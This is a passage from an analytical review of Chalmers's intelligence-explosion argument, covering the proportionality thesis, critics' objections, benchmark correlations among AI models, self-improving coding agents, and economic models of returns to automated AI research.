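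| System | Score | Gain | Logarithm of the score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI₀ | 100 | – | 2.000 | – |
| AI₁ | 110 | 10 | 2.041 | 0.041 |
| AI₂ | 120 | 10 | 2.079 | 0.038 |
| AI₃ | 130 | 10 | 2.114 | 0.035 |

On the original scale, each machine is 10 points better than the last, as the induction requires. On the logarithmic scale, δ is 0.041 but AI₂ gains only 0.038, so it doesn't count as significantly more intelligent than AI₁. The induction therefore fails, although the machines are the same. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another for which it fails.

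Rescoring can just as easily make a bounded series look unbounded. Suppose the machines score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, never reaching 120. If someone rescores them 1, 2, 3 and so on, by generation, every gain is the same size and the scores rise without limit, but the machines still never become much more intelligent than people. The induction here delivers an AIₙ for every n, but the inference from that endless series of machines to AI++ fails.

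To close the gap between endless gains and AI++, Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and defines AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Repeated multiplication by any fixed number above one eventually exceeds any such multiple. This works only if a system that scores 100 times as high deserves to be called superintelligent. In the rescored example, generation 100 has 100 times the score of generation 1 but is barely more intelligent. Chalmers therefore also requires the measure to agree well enough with ordinary judgements of intelligence.

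That requirement is reasonable but hard to apply. People can ordinarily rank a mouse, a child and a physicist by intelligence, but they can't judge how many times more intelligent one is than another. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make a related criticism in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. If design capacity is proportional to intelligence, then one equals the other multiplied by a constant, which makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied like numbers. If people can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, they can't formulate the proportionality thesis.

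The philosopher Daniel Dennett, another commentator, worried instead that any measure people devise will be distorted by their human perspective. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it leaves the question of multiplication open. Chalmers also gave a version of his argument that replaces general intelligence with specific abilities, such as programming, but these need suitable scales too.

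### How much of the thesis the argument needs

Few people would expect the proportionality thesis to hold for every possible system, all the way to infinity, so Chalmers weakens his assumptions in two ways.

Chalmers can restrict the thesis to one class of systems, such as those with a certain kind of design. The argument then requires only that people can build an AI+ of this class and that each such system can produce a significantly better one of the same class. The thesis can now fail for other systems without undermining the argument, but every machine in the class has to pass the relevant feature on to its successor.

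Chalmers can also limit the number of generations. If 100 increases of δ are enough for superintelligence, the thesis can fail at the 101st without affecting the conclusion. This is another reason the argument concerns only the moderate sense of "singularity". Physical limits to intelligence are an objection only if they take effect before AI++.

Bales and colleagues think that these restrictions make the thesis less outlandish than it first appears. They add that the gains could be indirect. A system that is 10 percent more intelligent might give human engineers ideas that lead, perhaps after years of chancy trial and error, to a different system that is 10 percent better at designing AI. This makes the thesis easier to believe, but it also makes the time limit harder to meet. If each of 49 generations took five years, the process would take about 245 years, far longer than "within decades"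 suggests. And if engineers do part of the work in every generation, the recursion is only partial.

The sequence could even start below the human level. A system might be much less intelligent than a person overall and still be able to improve itself significantly, or to design something significantly more intelligent. By the same reasoning, its successors would eventually reach AI, then AI+ and AI++, so nobody would have to build human-level AI directly. Yudkowsky's seed AI is meant to work this way.

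Chalmers is not sure that any such system exists. People are the clearest case of a system able to create something more intelligent than itself, but as of 2010 they had not done so. Chalmers mentions a theoretical example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, a design for self-improving programs that nobody had implemented. Schmidhuber wrote in his commentary that AI research was close to building such a system. Chalmers advised caution about researchers' bold claims for their own systems and noted that the implementation of Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory.

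### The exchanges with McDermott and Bringsjord

Chalmers counted seven of the 26 commentaries as wholeheartedly sceptical about a singularity, but found that only three of the seven engaged with his arguments in detail. McDermott and the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord wrote two of those three.

McDermott called the induction unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will approach a limit. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require each AIₙ₊₁ to be at least δ more intelligent than AIₙ. Since δ is the same for every generation, the gains can't shrink below it.

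Chalmers is right as a point of logic, but a definition can't make real machines improve by δ. If AI₅ can only design a machine that is better by less than δ, that machine doesn't count as AI₆, and the sequence ends at AI₅. McDermott's worry then becomes a reason to doubt that there will always be a next AIₙ, and so to doubt the proportionality thesis. Chalmers acknowledges that a critic can question this thesis, but says that McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so. Evidence about how quickly gains in AI design shrink in practice would give a reason.

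McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't require unlimited extendibility. He uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, for which a small, finite extension is enough. From there to AI++, he expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods. This clears up a misreading, but it makes the argument depend even more on the proportionality thesis, because new methods have to arrive fast enough to replace those that run out.

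Chalmers had a further reply in case machines turn out to be close to the limit of possible intelligence. McDermott allowed that there might be hundreds of AI+ systems. If they also ran extremely fast, they could at least match the being he imagines doing the Manhattan Project's work in a second. Chalmers thinks such a system would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. By his own definitions, however, extra speed is not extra intelligence, so this would not strictly be AI++. He claims only that it would be "something quite close to a singularity".

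Bringsjord based his objection on the theory of computation, which distinguishes problems an ordinary computer can solve, given enough time and memory, from problems no such computer can solve however long it runs. He argued that a machine of the ordinary class can never create one of a higher class that solves the second kind of problem, so ordinary AI would never lead to AI++. He also argued that human minds belong to the higher class and AI is confined to the ordinary one, so AI can't even reach the human level.

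Chalmers replied that a system's class doesn't determine its intelligence. If human minds belong to the ordinary class, then so do those of mice, apes, average people and Einstein, so the class spans a huge range of intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top, so there may be plenty of room above him for AI+ and AI++. An ordinary computer might also be able to build a machine of the higher class if nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, because its output could direct the assembly of a device that uses them.

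Chalmers saw little reason to place human minds in the higher class. If they do belong there, presumably some natural process in the brain puts them there, and engineers might build that process into an AI. His strongest and simplest answer, which uses the example of mice and Einstein, is that the extension and amplification premises concern intelligence in roughly the everyday sense, which Bringsjord's theorem does not address.

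Chalmers was disappointed with the commentaries because neither exchange tested the proportionality thesis directly. He also regretted that they did not discuss what he calls the structure of intelligence space, meaning how possible minds of different levels are related and how easily a designer can get from one to another.

At least one commentator did question the proportionality thesis, however. Awret reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity, and that designing a machine able to design as well as itself is much harder than Chalmers imagines. In his reply, Chalmers addresses a different claim by Aleksander, that people would need complete knowledge of themselves to design something more intelligent than a human. He answers that they could emulate a brain by brute force and understand it later by experimenting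 on the emulation, or could use machine learning or artificial evolution instead. This plausibly explains how people might build the first machines without fully understanding intelligence, but not whether those machines would be better designers than their builders, or by how much.

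## The argument restated for specific abilities

Chalmers's induction places every system on one scale of intelligence, and some critics deny that such a scale exists. A chess program can beat every grandmaster but be unable to plan a meal. If "intelligence" is only a loose name for many separate abilities, there may be no fact about which of two machines is more intelligent, and the claim that intelligence will explode has no clear meaning.

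A milder objection accepts the scale for people but not for machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single statistical factor, which psychologists call g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human scores. But abilities that go together in human brains might not go together in a machine with a different design.

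Chalmers replies that the argument does not depend on the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself and a link between that ability and the ones people care about.

### Programming and science

Chalmers calls the first ability G, which is unrelated to the psychologists' g. G is self-amplifying, meaning that any increase in it brings an equal or greater increase in the ability to create systems that have it. H is an ability people care about that rises along with G. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H.

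Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H, such as scientific reasoning. A good enough programmer can write a system that programs better, and that system can write an even better one. If systems that program better also tend to reason better about science, this loop will improve their scientific reasoning too, even though the loop itself doesn't involve science.

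Many of the abilities that would make a singularity important don't amplify themselves. Chalmers mentions doing philosophy, making weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy. A happy system isn't necessarily good at creating happier ones, so happiness could explode only if it were linked to something else that explodes.

### The formal version

Chalmers's formal version uses four definitions:

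- G(x) is a positive number that measures the programming ability of a system x, and H(x) does the same for its scientific reasoning.
- G′(x), read "G prime", is the highest programming score of any system that x is able to create.
- G strictly tracks G′ if a system with a higher G than another always has a G′ that is higher by at least the same ratio. A programmer who is 10 percent better can create a system that is at least 10 percent better.
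- G loosely tracks H if any level of H, however high, is guaranteed once G is high enough.

G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if people can create a better programmer than themselves and G strictly tracks G′ in all the systems that follow. The argument then needs only two premises:

1. Programming ability is self-amplifying, starting from people.
2. Programming ability loosely tracks scientific reasoning in the systems that follow.

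So, absent defeaters, both abilities will rise far beyond the human level.

The rest of the induction is the same as before. If people score 100 for programming and can create a system that scores 110, strict tracking means this system can create one that scores at least 121, which can create one that scores at least 133.1, and so on.

After n generations, the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. For a hundredfold gain, 1.1ⁿ must reach 100, so n must be at least log 100 / log 1.1 = 2 / 0.0414 ≈ 48.3. Rounding up gives the 49 generations mentioned earlier. With gains of 5 percent it would take 95 generations, and with gains of 20 percent it would take 26.

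Science may take longer. Chalmers gives a case in which a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G. If G grows 10 percent each generation, that takes log 1000 / log 1.1, or 73 generations.

Loose tracking also allows much slower progress than this. Suppose people score 100 for scientific reasoning too, and each doubling of programming ability adds 10 points to that score. After 49 generations, programming ability is over 100 times better, but the science score has risen only to about 167. A hundredfold gain in science would take about 7,200 generations. Both premises are true in this example, and the science score eventually reaches any given level, but hardly anyone would call this an explosion. A claim about decades requires a much tighter link between G and H than Chalmers states in his second premise.

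### Better programmers and better improvers

Programming is a natural choice for G because AI systems consist partly of code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write and edit code) that changes its own code. The system tests each new version on a coding benchmark and keeps an archive of versions from which it produces new ones. Because the agent improves itself by coding, the paper treats a higher coding score as evidence of a greater capacity for self-improvement. This assumes, in Chalmers's terms, that G tracks G′.

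*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's score on Polyglot, a coding benchmark, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. But *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well such agents score on coding benchmarks doesn't always match their potential for further self-improvement. An agent with a lower score may therefore be the better one to build on.

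A more direct way to measure G′ is to give an old improver and a new one the same starting program and compare the results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for recursive self-improvement, describes two such tests. In one, a system called STOP rewrote its own improvement program, and the new version helped when it ran on the language model GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or on Mixtral. In the other, an improver that an AI system discovered finished at 0.780 and one that people engineered finished at 0.782, a result the experimenters called inconclusive.

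These results give reason not to use a benchmark score as a measure of G. They are less direct evidence against strict tracking itself, because strict tracking concerns the best system an agent could create, and an experiment shows only what the agent did create in a limited number of attempts.

Besides writing code, creating a better AI system also requires choosing experiments, finding training data and interpreting the results. Chalmers allows for this by letting two abilities amplify each other, so that programming and scientific judgement together might produce more of both even if neither could do so alone. This makes the first premise easier to believe, but the more abilities G has to include, the more it resembles the general intelligence that the critics said nobody could measure.

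### Do AI abilities rise together?

Chalmers calls the possibility that G explodes while H does not a "correlation obstacle". For example, machines might become fantastic programmers without getting much better at solving scientific or social problems. In 2010 he considered it an open question how far different abilities would increase together, though he suspected that enough of them would for any explosion to be interesting.

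Benchmarks mostly agree about which existing models are better. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, a single scale of "general capability", which would make little sense if the benchmarks regularly disagreed.

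Another approach is to look for a common factor. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. With 12 tests, this sum would account for about a twelfth of the variation if the tests had nothing in common, and all of it if they measured the same thing perfectly. Factor analysis, a related method, can separate the variation that tests share from the variation peculiar to each one.

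Researchers have applied these methods to several collections of scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) uses the data behind the Capabilities Index. Krakauer collected published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

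| Analysis | What it covers | Variation the leading factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023, including coding, mathematics, video and computer use | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models on 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of them tests of paid professional work or tool use | 79% of all variation; 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share |
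| Krakauer | 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the analyses use different models, tests and methods. Epoch AI's is probably lowest in part because its tests are so varied. But all four analyses found one large factor, and in each it was the only factor clearly larger than chance would produce. Ilić and Gignac, in an earlier study of 591 models and 12 tests, put the figure at about 66 percent.

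Zhu cites one analysis that found three factors and another that found eight, and notes that the number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu's own data also contain some structure that a single number misses. An average of the other benchmarks predicted 77 percent of the variation in scores on professional work and tool use, while three factors predicted 81 percent. This small improvement disappeared under some prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data less well.

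### When one ability runs ahead

The exceptions matter most for the correlation obstacle, because they show which abilities need not go together. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second factor was only borderline significant, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, so Epoch AI called the factor "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also produce exceptional ability in mathematics.

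Mathematical ability has also improved faster than some other abilities. Krakauer divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period. The leading factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. These models excelled at hard mathematics and science questions more than at recalling facts or writing short programs. The later group contains only four models, though, so the drop may be due to chance. Krakauer also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge.

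A factor that explains 75 percent of the variation therefore allows large differences in particular abilities. If G is programming and H is scientific reasoning, the argument depends on how those two abilities change, and an average over a dozen tests can hide a gap between them.

### Why today's correlations don't settle the question

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Making a child's feet grow would not improve her reading. AI abilities might be linked in the same indirect way, since newer models are usually trained with more computing power, better data and better methods, and their developers want them to do well at everything.

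Release date has much the same effect as the children's age. Zhu found that it accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. When he removed the trend over time, that factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, although there are too few data to rule out chance as the cause. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from very different years inflates correlations, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything.

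Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world and developers' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

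The difference matters once AI systems direct their own improvement. In the deep world, a line of systems that aimed only at better programming would also get better at science, whereas in the contingent world their scientific ability would fall behind as soon as nobody was working on it. Both worlds are consistent with the high correlations among today's models, because people are working on nearly every ability.

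Programming is also unusually easy to improve automatically, since a computer can run a program and check the result. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites MetaRSI, a project whose proponents argue that recursive self-improvement must eventually work in sciences where argument, replication or measurement settles what is correct. Their experiments use coding and scientific problems with exact answers. A self-improving system could improve a lot on such problems without getting much better at the rest of science.

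### Creating the missing ability

Chalmers has a good reply to the correlation obstacle. It is enough for G to bring H′, the ability to create systems that have H, even if G doesn't bring H directly. A superb programmer that knew little biology might still be able to build a superb biologist. Chalmers makes the same point about happiness, which probably won't rise with skill at design, although skill at creating happy systems might. Those happy systems could even be separate from the main series of ever better designers.

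This reply works in the contingent world too. If each ability requires its own data and training, an AI that is good enough at developing AI systems can provide them, as human developers do now. The argument then depends on whether skill at improving one kind of system carries over to improving another.

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this. The original Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for improving agents were written for coding. The researchers applied it to predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and to designing the rewards that train a simulated robot. Its median score was zero on both tasks. After they adapted the instructions by hand to link coding to these tasks, it scored 0.59 on the first and 0.35 on the second.

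The researchers then built "hyperagents", which can rewrite their own method of improvement as well as the part that does the task. Without being adapted by hand, hyperagents scored 0.71 and 0.37 on the two tasks, about as well as the hand-adapted version. When the researchers moved them to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, the hyperagents' methods of improvement still worked, while the original method achieved almost nothing.

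The result is encouraging for H′, but the scores exaggerate the gain. The starting agents got zero on paper review and mathematics grading because they didn't give their answers in the required format, so some of the improvement came from learning the format. The language model inside each agent didn't change during the experiment. The result therefore shows that methods for improving the software around a model can carry over from one task to another, but not that a system good at programming could create a much better scientist than the underlying model allows.

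## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Even if skill at improving one kind of system carries over to another, an intelligence explosion can happen only if the gains continue for many generations without fading, as they would under the proportionality thesis. Philosophers have argued about this in general terms. More recently, economists have tried to estimate how much progress a given amount of AI research produces.

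### Gains that fade

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, meaning an obstacle that lies in the nature of intelligence and not in anyone's choices. In his example of fading gains (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on), the total soon levels off:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The first four generations reach 1.20 times the starting level, and all the later ones together add less than 0.02.

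Gains can also shrink without the total levelling off. Suppose they are 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, with each gain equal to 10 percent divided by the generation number. The total has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. The outcome therefore depends on whether the gains shrink, how fast they shrink and how long each generation takes.

Chalmers thinks a 10 percent rise in the relevant abilities would probably produce intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next rise much larger than 10 percent. As evidence, he compares Turing with an average person. He regards Turing's lead in design ability as relatively small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

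Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. It is also unclear that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These criticisms are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

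Chalmers also considers whether designers who improve a mind in small steps might get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes it worse. He answers that minds can vary in enormously many ways, so there should be many ways to improve them, and that designers can sometimes spot a promising design quite different from the current one and move straight to it. This gives a reason to think that progress could continue past the human level, but not that it would keep up its pace.

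### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. He calls the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He illustrates the idea with a nuclear reactor, though he warns that he isn't arguing by analogy. In a uranium pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team brought the first such pile to k = 1.0006 in Chicago in 1942, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because a small fraction of neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had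 given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both the size of each return and the delay before it.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If an AI invests an amount of work w and gets back only log(w), reinvestment achieves almost nothing. With w = 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, the return is 3, and after reinvestment it is 3.0013. Engineers might build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that millions of copies do little more than one.
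- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and for decades its growth has been roughly exponential. AI might simply raise the growth rate. Hanson's forecast for an economy of emulated brains, a doubling every month to a year, is an example.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** The evolutionary step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence may not require exponentially more effort. People have also had to make all their discoveries without enlarging their brains or speeding up their neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest in both.

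Yudkowsky calls his own summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". That evidence concerns blind selection, which may have little in common with engineering. The economic evidence is also limited, because it comes from a world in which nobody could improve the minds doing the research. He therefore proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it expects, so that historical data could contradict it.

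In *Superintelligence*, published a year later, Bostrom expressed the same problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I.

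- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps at quite a modest rate.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I², and growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and is a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months.

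Bostrom supported the third possibility with Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He supposed that software and hardware progress together had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, with roughly constant effort. If the same effort adds twice as much capacity in each period as in the one before, the effort needed per unit of added capacity halves each period.

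Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, since by 2014 chip makers needed 18 times as much research for each doubling as they had in 1971. This weakens Bostrom's case less than it might seem to, because at one doubling every two years, chip capacity rose about three-millionfold over the same period. The effort per added unit of capacity therefore still fell steeply, though not quite as fast as 1/I. Thorstad's stronger objection is that a chip with a million times as many transistors doesn't make a computer a million times as intelligent.

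Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Programmers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, or an AI could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that improvements like these are likely but points out that each could soon run out, and that people already have the Library of Congress.

### The threshold in the economists' model

Economists study the same loop with a quantity that researchers can try to measure. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be all the research that anyone has done so far on improving the software. The model says that

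A = Rʳ

The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research input doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, the research input must quadruple for efficiency to double once.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Three steps give the condition for acceleration:

1. To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
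2. The AI workforce has doubled since the previous doubling began, so it does research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before, which is 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes a year.

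| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times | 28% shorter | 19 days | 3.4 years |

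In every row, each improvement makes the next one harder. Progress still accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Even at r = 0.7, efficiency keeps doubling, though each doubling takes longer than the last, and it never levels off the way intelligence does in Chalmers's example. Above r = 1, efficiency in the equations becomes infinite in a finite time, which is physically impossible.

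A fuller version of the model splits r into two parts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour at work. The number λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The number β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns parameter r is λ/β, so the threshold is still r = 1, but the pace depends on both numbers, because each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With r = 1.25, each doubling is 13 percent shorter than the last if λ is 1, but only 7 percent shorter if λ is 0.5. People who agree on r can therefore still disagree about how sudden an explosion would be.

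### Estimates of r

Many of the estimates go back to work from 2024. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found r to be about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes that study as the most detailed on software research and concludes that the returns may be high enough for an explosion but that the evidence is inconclusive.

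In 2025 Eth and Davidson argued that r could well be high enough for AI progress to accelerate once AI systems had automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also from 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated the chances of different degrees of acceleration. They ran many simulations, each with different values for r, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. At least three years of AI progress fitted into one year in about 60 percent of the runs, and at least ten years did in about 20 percent.

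These percentages are only as good as the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose for their inputs. They are also not independent of Eth and Davidson's argument, since Davidson and Houlden say that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent credible intervals, which should each contain the true value with 90 percent probability, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would slow down.

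Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate under the central estimates if nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

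The value of λ in this calculation is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that researchers get in each other's way and that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. This correction doesn't change the conclusion, but an r below 1 would.

The data also have more basic problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. This misses ideas from neighbouring fields and could make the estimate of r too high or too low. They also measured training efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. The feedback loop depends more directly on how little computing power it takes to run a system, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar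 for both.

Another problem is that laboratories used more and more computing power throughout the period the data cover, which probably makes the estimates too high. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the model may have come from the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips might have gained much less from it.

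Other omissions make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better software for using tools. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

The evidence therefore weakly favours an r somewhat above 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and recommend targeted experiments. An experiment could hold computing power fixed while varying the number of researchers, which never happened in the historical record.

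### Computing power for experiments

The threshold of r = 1 assumes that research labour is the only input that matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses others that could run short: human labour for tasks that AI can't do, data, and computing power for training systems, running them and testing ideas. If any of these ran short, better AI would speed up research less.

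The sharpest disagreement is about computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. But those researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and more efficient software doesn't increase the supply.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing and choosing their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips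 soon stops helping.

The value of σ makes a large difference. Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments have equal weight, and AI multiplies the number of researchers by 100 while computing power stays the same. With σ = 2.58, the effective amount of research rises about 35-fold. With σ = 0.5, it doesn't double, no matter how many more researchers are added.

Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for an explosion in each case:

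- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour in research must exceed 1. If labour and computing power have equal weight, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, each improvement has to make the next proportional improvement easier to find, even with no increase in research. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, and point out that human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

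They estimated σ from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories shifted their spending towards it. This suggests that computing and researchers are substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

However, laboratories may need experiments close in size to their largest training runs, which have grown enormously. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not replace them with researchers. In this version of the model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

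So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the second result rests on a particularly weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each laboratory used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what it used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run is its research computing divided by its training computing, so their assumption kept that number constant, and the data could not show how laboratories respond when it changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

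A laboratory could escape the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but show that a fixed ability to extrapolate does not change the conditions for an explosion; the ability has to keep improving as AI improves. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might learn to do it better. But researchers may also learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. Chan and colleagues conclude that only more data can settle the question.

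Davidson and Houlden include experiments in their simulations and hold the computing power for them constant, so they didn't get 60 percent simply by ignoring the need for chips. Still, we can't be much more certain of that figure than of the answer to the question about σ.

Chan and colleagues also report that a large training run can take three months or more, but on their central estimates, the tenth doubling of software efficiency would take about 12 days. That pace is possible only if most improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the time needed to go once around the feedback loop is a neglected limit, and that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the loop. Delayed neutrons similarly limited how fast the chain reaction in Fermi's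 pile could grow.

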